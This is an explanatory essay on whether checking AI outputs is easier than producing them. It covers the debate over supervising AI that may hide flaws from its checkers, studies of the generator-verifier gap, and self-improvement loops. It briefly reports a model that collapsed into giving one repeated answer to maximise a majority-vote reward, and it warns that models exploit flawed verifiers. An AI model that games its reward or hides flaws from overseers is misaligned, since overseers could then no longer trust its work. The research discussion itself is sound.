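Some plans for supervising advanced AI rely on checking work being generally easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave this as one of five reasons for optimism about using AI for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He called it "a very general principle that holds across many domains", including alignment research. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he considered a model that writes an entire code base. People wouldn't reliably find the bugs themselves, but if another model pointed out a possible bug, they could judge much more easily whether it was real.

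John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He argued that the intuition that checking is easier than generating comes from P and NP, but NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP supports only the weaker claim that checking is easier than generating when checking is easy. As a counterexample, he pointed out that it is trivial to write a program that halts, but no general method can verify whether any given program halts.

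Several commenters replied that Wentworth had changed the task. In factoring, the generator answers a question set by someone else. In his example, the generator chooses a program and leaves the verifier to answer a question about it. The verifier could require a proof and reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow. One commenter added that for a fixed yes/no question, checking needn't be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the proposed proof and solve the problem itself. This is a good reply for questions with one right answer but a weaker one for tasks with many, because writing one safe program doesn't help anyone judge whether a different program is safe.

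Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, replied that most people's intuitions come from everyday experience rather than from P and NP. It is easier to review a paper than to write one, and easier to tell that software is useful than to build it. He thought borderline cases that are hard to judge mattered little when people delegate work. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller one if the first is too close to six inches to measure easily.

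Wentworth answered that asking again is less promising when the other party may be trying to fool the checker. He thought that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

Christiano accepted the point about arbitrary software, but argued that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a problem. An attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere, but once someone reports the flaw, checking the report is usually easy. Like Leike, he suggested using AI systems to find and report such flaws. He challenged Wentworth to name a vulnerability that was hard to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

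Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such cases even if they were common, and cited the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that people can fail to follow a correct objection. Another commenter pointed out that juries could be unreliable for other reasons, such as misunderstanding or ignoring the legal criteria. Christiano's evidence was more direct, because in software someone can settle the argument by carrying out the attack. He also looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly easily once someone explained it. But human programmers wrote those entries, so they are weak evidence about what a more capable AI could hide. Reviewers also can't always run the code, and Leike himself left open whether evaluating code is easier than writing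 it when they aren't allowed to.

A commenter also asked how this process of finding and fixing flaws would end. People could confirm and fix each problem an AI reported, many times over, without learning whether any problems remained. This is a serious difficulty for Christiano's proposal if the aim is to be sure that a system is safe, but it matters less if the aim is to get useful work from the system while catching a reasonable share of its mistakes.

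In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that Christiano actually held a stronger view: that checking is generally "easy" in some sense, so delegation is broadly workable. Wentworth rejected this view, partly because of the ordinary goods around his house. One reader commented that most real problems are outside NP, since nobody can easily write down a test for which refrigerator best serves their long-term values. This shows that checking can be hard, but a refrigerator's hidden flaws count against the claim that checking is easier than finding only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them.

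Even when checking is easier than finding, the advantage may be too small to rely on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, agreed that evaluation is easier, estimating that a paper takes months or years to write but only a couple of hours to judge. Aaron Scher's *Note on something from the superalignment section* argues that a couple of hours is enough only in some cases. Aschenbrenner also expected the advantage to be limited, since GPT-3 couldn't have reliably detected bad behavior by GPT-4.

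## How the gap varies by task

Qwen-2 72B solved small Sudoku puzzles 9% of the time. Song and colleagues nearly tripled its accuracy by keeping only the answers the model itself rated correct. The same filtering raised its accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point on trivia questions, and by between 2 and 3 points in mathematics, where most of the measurements come from.

### Mathematics with short answers

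A larger model makes fewer mistakes and may also be better at noticing them, so having models check their own answers mixes the two effects. To separate them, Song and colleagues had models of different sizes from the Qwen-2 and Llama-2 families check one another's answers. The gap grew with the verifier's pretraining compute when the generator was held fixed, and shrank as the generator got stronger when the verifier was held fixed. When a smaller model checked a larger one, filtering the larger model's answers didn't always help.

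The first result doesn't show that checking an answer is easier than finding one, because a strong verifier can solve the problem itself and reject every answer that differs from its own. A better test would compare the accuracy of the accepted answers with the accuracy of the verifier's own answers. If the accepted answers are no more accurate, checking gave no gain over having the verifier solve the problems itself.

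Song and colleagues also conclude that small models can't improve themselves by filtering, which seems too strong. They base this on the finding that nearly every method of checking gave models such as Qwen-2 0.5B a gap of zero or less. In another comparison, the same model had a gap of 3.4 points at the best cut-off when it gave one-word verdicts, but 0.2 when it reasoned before its verdict and 0.6 when it gave marks out of ten. Very small models may have some ability to judge a solution but lose it when they have to reason in writing first.

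The gap combines two abilities, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured them separately in 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using each model as both generator and verifier. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics (from school exercises to olympiad questions), 1,196 college-level exam questions and 901 verbal reasoning problems. Each model answered each problem 64 times. Verifiers then judged eight of those answers, half of them right where possible, and reasoned in writing before each verdict.

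Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accepted right answers more often on easier problems, meaning those the models solved more often on average. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often verifiers rejected wrong answers. In the transcripts, verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, which may explain the pattern. On a hard problem, the verifier's own answer was more likely to be wrong, which led it to reject a right one.

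The generator's strength affected verifiers' judgments of wrong answers much more than their judgments of right ones. Most verifiers accepted over 70% of right answers whichever model had written them. But Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B (its false-positive rate $e$). Even if it accepted every right solution, the ratio $t/e$ would be only 3.1 for Llama's solutions and 1.2 for Qwen3-32B's. If each generator were right half the time, filtering could raise accuracy to at most 76% for Llama and 55% for Qwen3-32B.

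Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so harder problems don't explain this difference. In the cases they examined, weak generators contradicted themselves, which the verifier could detect. Strong generators made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at verifying answers, but the relationship depended on difficulty. It was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10–30% of the time, verification accuracy leveled off at around 65%. Accuracy here is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing gives 50%. On hard verbal reasoning problems, accuracy was below 50%, which means the verifiers accepted a larger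 share of wrong answers than of right ones. Filtering with them would on average make a generator worse.

When GPT-4o filtered the answers, weak-to-medium generators gained the most. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma-2 9B trailed Gemma-2 27B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points after. The weakest generators gained less, which fits the arithmetic in the second section, since a generator that is rarely right gives the filter few correct answers to keep. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the stronger generators, never gained more than about 10 points at any difficulty level, and GPT-4o filtered its answers only slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B did.

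Most of these models didn't produce long chains of thought by default. Zhou and colleagues report that the main patterns also held for reasoning models, though longer reasoning improved verification and changed how verifiers handled wrong answers. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to newer models. The effect of generator strength is more likely to hold for them, because newer generators also make subtler mistakes.

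### Trivia

Song and colleagues gave the Qwen-2 models 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. Accuracy rose from 14% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 41% for the 72-billion one, but no model gained as much as a point from filtering. They had expected this because, they reasoned, a model can answer a trivia question only if its training included the fact, and checking the answer adds nothing.

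Davidson and colleagues instead suggest that the gap is missing because the models had seen these facts often enough in training to recall them. But even the largest model got 59% of the questions wrong, so exposure could account for the missing gap only if nearly every fact were either familiar enough to recall or too rare even to recognize. This would also have to be true at every model size. Yet Davidson and colleagues found that larger models learned facts faster, so a fact that the 72-billion-parameter model can recall should often be one that a smaller model can only recognize.

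The two studies also measured different things, because Davidson and colleagues showed models the right answer, while Song and colleagues let them choose only among answers they had written themselves. Their sampling drew each token from only the most likely ones that together made up 90% of the probability, which removes many rare right answers before the verifier can score them. In *Inside-Out*, adding the right answers missing from the samples helped far more than choosing among the sampled ones.

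The Natural Questions result is good evidence that these models can't improve their trivia answers by filtering them, at least using the one-word verdicts that produced the published figures. But it is much weaker evidence that they can't recognize facts they fail to recall.

Zhou and colleagues used the same verifier to filter weaker and stronger models' answers to college exam questions. This typically shrank the difference between the models by 40–50%, more than in mathematics. But the questions were multiple-choice, and many of the science ones require calculation. The verifier may also have known more than the weaker generators, so some of the improvement may have come from knowledge it could have used to answer the questions itself.

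### Puzzles

A completed 4×4 Sudoku has the numbers 1 to 4 once each in every row, column and 2×2 block. Song and colleagues used 288 such puzzles, each with a single solution, and had models reason in writing both when solving and when checking. Filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%. The smaller Qwen-2 models solved at most about 2% of the puzzles and gained nothing from filtering. In the other model families, too, only the largest models benefited.

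Song and colleagues present Sudoku as a standard example of a problem that is harder to solve than to check, but the complexity result behind this applies to grids that can grow without limit. Only 288 completed 4×4 grids exist, so a program could solve any 4×4 puzzle by trying them all. Complexity theory therefore gives little reason to expect a gap at this size, though finding the right grid still takes a person or a language model more steps than checking one.

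The smaller models' failure to check a grid is more surprising, because the task takes only twelve short checks of the rows, columns and blocks, and a comparison with the numbers given. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% of the puzzles. If its right answers were spread evenly over the puzzles, a verifier that accepted right grids only twice as often as wrong ones would have raised this to about 4%. With the model's own verdicts, accuracy was 2.0%, so those verdicts carried practically no information. Song and colleagues suspect that models see a good deal of checked mathematics in training but very little checked Sudoku, though they formed this hypothesis after seeing the results and didn't test it.

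An earlier OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), trained models on 100,000 examples of each of four artificial tasks, and then on 100,000 examples of right and wrong answers to judge. The tasks were adding six-digit numbers, alphabetizing words, answering pairs of reading-comprehension questions, and 3-SAT, which requires choosing true or false for each variable in a formula so that every clause is satisfied.

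For each question, Saunders and colleagues sampled two answers, kept the one that the model rated as less likely to be flawed, and compared its accuracy with that of a single sample. This selection improved accuracy on every task, except when a model couldn't do the task at all. The result is consistent with the idea that practice in checking matters, but they didn't test models that hadn't practiced.

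The models were also trained to point out a specific flaw in an answer, such as a wrong digit in a sum or an unsatisfied clause. A program checked whether the flaw was real and, if so, counted the answer as bad. On addition problems and reading comprehension, choosing answers this way worked better than relying on the model's yes/no judgment. Part of the reason is that a model could name a flaw it was unsure about, and the program would discard the criticism if it was false.

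In 3-SAT, the yes/no judgment worked better. An assignment is wrong only if it leaves some clause unsatisfied, but a network could judge it wrong without being able to name that clause. It could combine weak evidence about many clauses into a fairly reliable verdict without being confident about any one of them.

### Summaries and criticism

The main task in the same study was closer to ordinary writing. Models summarized one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, and paid labelers judged the summaries. Using the model's own judgment to choose between two summaries led to better summaries, and larger models seemed to gain slightly more. Choosing based on the flaws the model could name helped less, and the difference remained in larger models.

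Saunders and colleagues take this to mean that models may have relevant knowledge they don't put into words. They also offer the less interesting explanation that a model could learn to recognize the style of labelers whose summaries had more flaws. Such a model would often be right that a summary was flawed without having any information about the flaw. 3-SAT doesn't allow this shortcut, because its answers come from a program or a model and have no such style.

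To test how well people check writing, Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Other labelers then listed all the flaws they could find, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they also saw eight criticisms written by a model. The share of their criticisms that the summary's writer considered valid barely changed, from 73% without help to 71% with it.

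This gives some support to Paul Christiano's argument, discussed in the previous section, that people can confirm a flaw more easily than they can find it. But even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws in summaries of texts short enough to read in a few minutes. Saunders and colleagues warn that evaluation isn't always easier than generation. Someone judging a plan to address climate change may need to answer hard economic questions, which may depend on climate predictions.

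These measurements also depend on who the judges are. Labelers agreed only about 75% of the time when comparing two summaries or two criticisms, so a model could have a positive gap according to one group of labelers and none according to another.

### When generating seems easier than judging

Some studies report the opposite gap. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models acquire the ability to generate more readily than the ability to understand, whereas people usually need to understand something before they can produce it well. Their formal claim compares models with people. Let $g$ be performance at generating and $u$ performance at understanding on a task $t$. The paradox holds if

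$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t)\ \Rightarrow\ u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a reasonably large margin. A person who generates as well as the model should, in other words, understand clearly better than the model does.

This can be true even if the model judges better than it generates. Suppose that people and a model both write acceptable replies 80% of the time, but people pick the right reply from a list 95% of the time and the model 85%. The model has a positive gap of 5 points, but it judges 10 points worse than people, so it satisfies the formula for any margin below 10 points. West and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their image tests, where the models that judged images were less accurate than people but more accurate than the image generator. The judges and the generator were different models, so these tests don't measure how well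 a model judges its own work.

The language tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense reasoning. Crowd workers graded the models' written responses, and the models also chose the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the models wrote better responses than people did but was worse than people at choosing the correct one. Both models showed this pattern on seven sets.

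These comparisons partly depend on how many answers count as right. A model continuing a conversation can write any sensible reply, but on the multiple-choice version it must pick the one the test's designers had in mind. People face the same difference, so comparing models with people is still informative, but subtracting one of a model's scores from the other is not a reliable way to measure the gap.

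The choice of wrong options had an even larger effect. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 picked the right one 100% of the time when the wrong options were clearly off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People remained accurate on both versions. A researcher could therefore report either a large positive gap or a large negative one for the same model and documents, depending on which wrong options they used.

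West and colleagues also asked models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. In general, people who read the models' texts answered questions about them more accurately than the models that had written them. The researchers assumed that people would answer almost perfectly about their own texts, which is plausible for short passages, but they didn't test it.

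This second test measures reading comprehension rather than whether a model can judge a proposed answer, so it is further from verification as this field usually defines it. It does show that models that produce a good text can't always use the information in it, even when given the text.

*The Generative AI Paradox* studied models from 2023, and it is unclear whether its findings hold for those of 2026. West and colleagues suggest one explanation, that training rewards a model for reproducing expert-like text and encourages understanding only where it helps with that. Developers now also train models to reach correct answers and to reason before responding, which should help most with the simpler mistakes, such as the one about the house designs. A fair test would need new measurements of people as well as models, because the claim is about how the two differ.

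Davidson and colleagues argue that the paradox doesn't contradict their findings, because West and colleagues studied a different kind of task. They leave open the question of when the two gaps point in opposite directions. Their own results on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 show no general reversal for facts. The closest case to a reversal is a retrained model that never gives an outdated answer but still accepts it.

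*GuessBench* (2025) reports a more recent reversal in Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. Gemini-2.0-Flash named what a player had built 40% of the time. When asked to draw builds for 100 of the same answers, it succeeded 80% of the time. A drawing counted as correct if it contained the right objects and looked as if someone could have built it in the game.

The 40-point difference is less surprising given how the two tasks differ. The model can draw the most recognizable castle it can produce, but to name a player's build it has to interpret someone else's arrangement of blocks, which may be unclear. Naming a build is also open-ended, so neither task tests whether the model can judge a proposed answer. A closer test would show the model a build with a candidate name and ask whether they match.

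### What makes the gap large or small

A gap is easier to exploit when an answer contains what is needed to check it. A completed Sudoku grid or a 3-SAT assignment does, but the name of a capital city or the final number in a word problem doesn't. The smaller models' failure on Sudoku shows that even a short check helps only if the verifier can carry it out. A model may therefore need practice at a kind of check during training, and to verify a fact it also needs to have seen that fact.

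If the answer contains no such evidence, a verifier can solve the problem again and compare. How well this works depends on whether the generator and the verifier make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets a problem right with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. When it checks an answer with a second attempt, it accepts the right answer with probability $p$ and the wrong one with probability $1-p$. The accuracy of the accepted answers is then

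$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

Checking raises accuracy from 70% to 84% at $p=0.7$, but lowers it from 30% to 16% at $p=0.3$. If the model's mistakes were instead spread evenly over ten wrong answers, it would rarely make the same one twice, and checking would raise accuracy from 30% to 65%, even though the verifier would be no better at solving the problem.

This may be why verifiers did worse than chance on Zhou and colleagues' hard verbal reasoning problems. The problems were multiple-choice, so a tempting wrong option could mislead both the generator and the verifier. This is also a reason to be cautious about tests with a fixed list of options, which allow few different mistakes.

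Using a second model as the verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the generator. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are made by different companies, on questions about closing values of the S&P 500. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent. A second model would still catch some of the first one's errors, though fewer than its accuracy suggests.

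Solving the problem again is less useful for checking a written proof. Two valid proofs of the same theorem can look different, and a faulty proof can reach a true conclusion, so the verifier has to examine the steps. The mathematics measurements above count a solution as right if its final answer is right, so they are little evidence of how well models would grade proofs. Strong generators produce consistent but mistaken arguments, which suggests that proofs would be harder to grade than final answers.

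Experimenters who write the alternatives control how plausible the wrong answers are, as with GPT-4's summaries. In ordinary use, their plausibility depends on the generator, so a verifier that worked well with last year's model may add little to this year's.

The table below lists the main measurements. Their sizes can't be compared directly, because some are gains from filtering and others are differences between two tests.

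| Task | Direction of the gap | Size | Models | Study and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, own answers | Positive | 2.1 to 2.5 points | Qwen-2 72B | Song and colleagues, 2024 |
| Mathematics, exam and verbal reasoning questions, strong generator | Positive | About 10 points at most | Qwen2.5-72B, checked by GPT-4o | Zhou and colleagues, 2025 |
| Hard verbal reasoning | Negative on average | Verdicts worse than chance | 14 open models and GPT-4o | Zhou and colleagues, 2025 |
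| Trivia, own answers | None | Under 1 point | Qwen-2 models | Song and colleagues, 2024 |
| Newly learned invented facts | Positive, usually temporary | Verdicts well above chance, recall near zero | Eight open models | Davidson and colleagues, 2026 |
| Index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers | None on average after allowing for guessing | −2 to +1 points | Five GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models | Davidson and colleagues, 2026 |
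| 4×4 Sudoku | Positive in the largest models only | 17 points | Qwen-2 72B | Song and colleagues, 2024 |
| 3-SAT, addition and summaries | Positive | Varies by task | OpenAI models trained to judge answers | Saunders and colleagues, 2022 |
| Dialogue, summaries and common sense | Negative relative to people | 7 of 13 sets for both models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | West and colleagues, 2023 |
| Drawing and naming Minecraft builds | Negative | 40 points | Gemini-2.0-Flash | *GuessBench*, 2025 |

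## Self-verification in self-improvement loops

If the answers a model judges correct are more accurate than its answers overall, a developer can train the model on them and then repeat the process with the improved model. The process needs no answer key, so in principle it could continue for as long as there are questions, but it usually stops helping after a few rounds and can make the model much worse.

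### One round and its bound

In each round, the model samples many answers to each question and scores them. The developer discards the low-scoring answers or gives them less weight, then trains the model to imitate what remains. If the developer discards answers, this is ordinary training on the ones kept. The softer version is reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own score as the reward, makes answers with higher rewards more likely, and penalizes the model for moving too far from its previous version.

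Song and colleagues give a lower bound on the improvement. Let $f_t$ be the model at the start of round $t$ and $g$ the verifier, which in self-verification is $f_t$ itself. The term $\mathrm{gap}(f_t,g)$ is the accuracy gained by filtering, as defined in the second section. Training never copies the filtered answers perfectly, so let $\varepsilon_{\text{update}}$ be the most by which the new model's accuracy can differ from theirs. The filtered answers beat the old model by exactly the gap, and the new model falls short of them by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{update}}$, so

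$$J(f_{t+1})-J(f_t)\ \ge\ \mathrm{gap}(f_t,g)-\varepsilon_{\text{update}}$$

If a model is right 30% of the time, its filtered answers are right 60% of the time, and the training error is 5 percentage points, the new model must be right at least 55% of the time.

The gap is zero if the samples don't vary, as with greedy decoding, or if the scores are unrelated to correctness. Song and colleagues report that the training error is often small. The bound applies to questions like those in training, so it doesn't cover harder ones.

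Accuracy can also rise after training for reasons unrelated to verification. When Song and colleagues trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 models, both became more accurate than the filtered answers they had learned from, because they had learned to put the final answer in the format the grader required. This is a good reason to measure the gap directly instead of comparing a model's accuracy before and after training.

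### Model size and repeated rounds

These experiments used base models, which have not been trained for conversation, and most were released in 2024. The smallest models gained nothing from most ways of checking, and neither did two older model families. When models marked answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that this gap is linear in the logarithm of compute, with a different slope for each model family, so each tenfold increase in compute would add the same amount within a family.

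This is weaker evidence for self-improvement at scale than it seems, because the bound contains the plain gap, which showed no clear trend with compute.

Song and colleagues ran the loop for several rounds on school mathematics with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. With one-word verdicts, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap was nearly gone after one round. The pattern was the same on a harder mathematics benchmark.

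The sum from the second section shows how this can happen. Filtering doubled the probability of the right answer, 12, to 60%, but the remaining 40% went to 10, a wrong answer that the verifier scored just as highly. Suppose training reproduces these probabilities exactly and the scores stay the same. In the next round both answers pass, so filtering removes nothing and the gap is zero, although the model is still wrong 40% of the time. The softer weighting with $\beta=0.5$ approaches the same limit gradually, with accuracies of 44%, 53%, 57% and 59% over the first four rounds.

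The models' answers also became less diverse. Song and colleagues measured coverage after each round, and it rose for small numbers of samples but fell for large ones. They suggest that the models couldn't verify rare correct answers, so the loop removed them and converged on wrong ones.

A simple model of checking produces both effects. In the previous section, a model with a single favorite wrong answer checked each answer with a second attempt, which raised accuracy from 70% to 84% on some questions and lowered it from 30% to 16% on others. After training on the accepted answers and repeating the process, these become 97% and 3%. If two-thirds of the questions start at 70% and the rest at 30%, average single-try accuracy rises from 57% to 66% over the two rounds, but coverage with 32 samples falls from almost 100% to 88%. A developer who tracked only single-try accuracy would see steady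 progress while the model lost right answers that a better verifier could have found later.

### Sharpening

The data-processing inequality from information theory implies that a model can't create new information by training on its own output. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain how such training can still help. The model may already contain information that is hard to use when it generates answers, and training makes that information easier to use. They call this sharpening.

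Let $\pi_{\text{base}}$ be the original model and $r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)$ a score that it gives to answer $y$ for question $x$, with no outside feedback. A sharpened model $\hat\pi$ answers with whatever scores highest:

$$\hat\pi(x)\approx\arg\max_y\ r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x;\pi_{\text{base}})$$

A user could get close to this by sampling many answers each time and taking the highest-scoring one. Training the model on such answers does this compute-intensive search in advance, so a single sample is enough afterwards.

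For their theorems, Huang and colleagues use the simplest score, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole answer. A model can fail to produce its own most likely answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts with A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly between two endings. The other 40% of the time, it starts with B and then uses one particular ending 90% of the time. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer with a probability of 30%, while the best answer starting with B has a probability of 36%. So a single model can have a computational gap between calculating the probability of a given answer, which is easy, and finding the most likely answer, which is NP-hard in the worst case.

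Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that the most likely of 50 sampled answers was often more accurate than the greedy one. In some of these cases they also trained the model on its most likely answers, which improved performance significantly. Sharpening works only if likely answers tend to be right, which the theory assumes. In the sum above, the original model's most likely answer, 14, was wrong. The target of reinforcement learning with this score and $\beta=1$ would be probabilities proportional to the squares of the old ones, which would raise 14 from 50% to 66% and lower 12 from 30% to 24%.

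For self-improvement to work, the best answers must also be likely enough to appear among the samples. Huang and colleagues prove that when this condition holds, training on the highest-scoring samples is about as efficient as any method can be in the worst case. They also prove that reinforcement learning can work without this condition if it deliberately explores unusual answers.

Sharpening explains why the gap closes. Once the generator prefers the same answers as the verifier, the verifier has nothing left to correct. The loop uses up its own signal unless the verifier improves too, and in the experiments of Song and colleagues it evidently didn't improve enough. (Whether a model already knew the answers that sharpening brings out is a question for a later section.)

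### Wrong answers that pass the check

The verifier in the second section multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4, which raised accuracy from 30% to 63% among the answers it accepted. If a developer trains a model on those answers, 37% of the examples are wrong, and the model learns to imitate them too.

How much this matters in later rounds depends on whether the verifier keeps making the same mistakes. If its mistakes are independent from round to round, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4, and accuracy rises from 63% to 87% and then 96%. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, the remaining wrong answers pass again and accuracy stays at 63%. The rapid loss of the gap looks more like the second case. Self-verification makes this case likely, because a misunderstanding that leads a model to write a wrong answer can also lead it to accept that answer.

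Stroebl and colleagues expect imperfect verifiers to limit training as well as search, because training sets built by resampling will contain mislabeled examples. They infer this from their programming tests and didn't train any models. In those tests, some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited samples, because too many of the programs that passed the ordinary unit tests were wrong.

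Those wrong programs were also less readable. For example, they followed the requested naming conventions less often. A model trained on them might therefore learn to write code that is harder to read as well as incorrect. Stroebl and colleagues also warn that a model trained against a flawed verifier may learn to exploit its flaws.

If they had used the ordinary tests both to filter the programs and to grade them, every accepted program would have counted as correct, and they would not have seen the problem. A developer who judges a self-improvement loop by the loop's own verifier misses the verifier's errors for the same reason.

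### Training on majority votes

Shafayat and colleagues ran a closed loop for much longer, with majority voting as the verifier. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer to that problem, and 0 otherwise. They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a match with the true answer. They tested both methods on competition problems outside the training sets.

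For a while, the votes worked surprisingly well. On two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy was about the same as with true answers. On the third and hardest, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of the final accuracy that true answers gave. In all three cases, accuracy was roughly double the original model's. Some of that gain could come from learning the answer format, but this would presumably have helped the model trained on true answers just as much.

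On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers kept improving accuracy gradually. The model's reward jumped just as its accuracy fell. When the researchers read its output, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer for almost every problem. The reward is based on how well the model's answers match each other, so a model that always gives the same answer gets the maximum reward without solving anything. More training on one of the easier sets eventually caused a collapse as well.

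The researchers tried three remedies. One was to stop training near the peak by tracking accuracy on a labeled 1% of the problems, but this requires some correct answers. Another was to take all the votes from the original model, which kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. With fixed votes, the model can no longer earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every problem. The similar accuracy fits the sharpening account, since the original model's votes already contained most of the useful signal.

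The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. This prevented a collapse over three passes through the data and brought accuracy close to that of training with true answers on the full set. It worked even when the researchers chose the easy problems by how strongly the original model's votes agreed, which requires no answer key. The drawback is that the model trains only on problems where it is already fairly consistent.

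### Learning from easy puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* tests whether a closed loop can take a model from problems it can check to harder ones. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out from their statements which people lie. Puzzles with more people are harder, and every puzzle has exactly one solution.

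The researchers had Gemma 3 models write several solutions to each puzzle and judge each solution several times. They kept solutions with fairly consistent verdicts, paired accepted ones with rejected ones, and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. For comparison, they replaced the model's verdicts with true labels. The table shows accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people |
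|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Own verdicts on 2–3 people | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% |
| True labels on 2–3 people | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% |
| Own verdicts on 2–3, then own verdicts on 4–5 | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Own verdicts on 2–3, then true labels on 4–5 | 80.8% | 60.9% | 29.8% |

Training on small puzzles helped with larger ones, but even with true labels on the small puzzles, the model failed most of the largest, so poor transfer isn't peculiar to self-verification. The second stage provides the clearest evidence against the closed loop. After the same start, training on puzzles with four or five people raised accuracy on them by about 4 points when the model supplied the verdicts and by about 15 when the researchers supplied true labels. The model could still tell good solutions from bad ones to some extent, but its verdicts were a much weaker signal than true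 labels on the puzzles where it most needed to improve.

In the study, every closed method scores 8 to 13 percentage points below the best result from true labels, which took two stages of training. When both use one stage, the difference is about 6 points.

For the 1-billion-parameter model, the loop raised overall accuracy only from 7.8% to 8.4% at the best cut-off and lowered it at the other three. The 12-billion-parameter model improved much more, from 47.5% to 52.8%, when it criticized and rewrote its rejected solutions. One round of true labels gave 53.6%, and on the largest puzzles the two methods did about equally well. This result is an exception to the general pattern, though the study doesn't compare it with more than one round of true labels for this model size.

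In the simplest version of the loop, accuracy in one try improved, but coverage with 32 samples barely changed. According to the study, this supports sharpening, because training made existing solutions more likely without adding many new ones.

Results on ordinary mathematics were modest. After training on 20,000 problems, many without a checkable answer, the 4-billion-parameter model improved by 1.6 points on a standard benchmark and not at all on school mathematics. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't reliably judge solutions to open-ended problems, but they couldn't confirm this without an answer key.

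### Training a model only to verify

A self-improvement loop would last longer if the verifier improved along with the generator. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that training a model only to judge its own solutions can make it about as good at solving problems as training it to solve them.

The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps. In one condition, the model earned a reward for solving a mathematics problem correctly. In the other, it earned a reward only for judging correctly whether one of its own solutions was right. The table gives average accuracy and solution length on six mathematics benchmarks:

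| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to verify | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The accuracy differences are small and vary by benchmark. On one set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 18.1% of the time when trained to solve and 11.7% when trained to verify. The difference in length is much larger. The researchers think that a model that can recognize its own mistakes does less unnecessary checking. When they planted errors in partly written solutions, the model trained to verify recovered more often. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the highest average for the smallest and largest models, at 22.7% and 40.3% respectively.

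The study also claims that learning to solve problems didn't improve verification, so the benefit runs in only one direction. This holds for the two smaller models. But training the 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems raised its accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 64.5% to 68.8%, nearly as much as training it to verify, which raised it to 69.5%.

These results challenge the idea that verification helps training only by filtering answers. They don't show that a closed loop can keep going, because the researchers used reference answers to decide which judgments were right. The researchers also dropped any problem the model got wrong on every attempt, so the method provides no training signal on those problems.

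### Loops with an outside check

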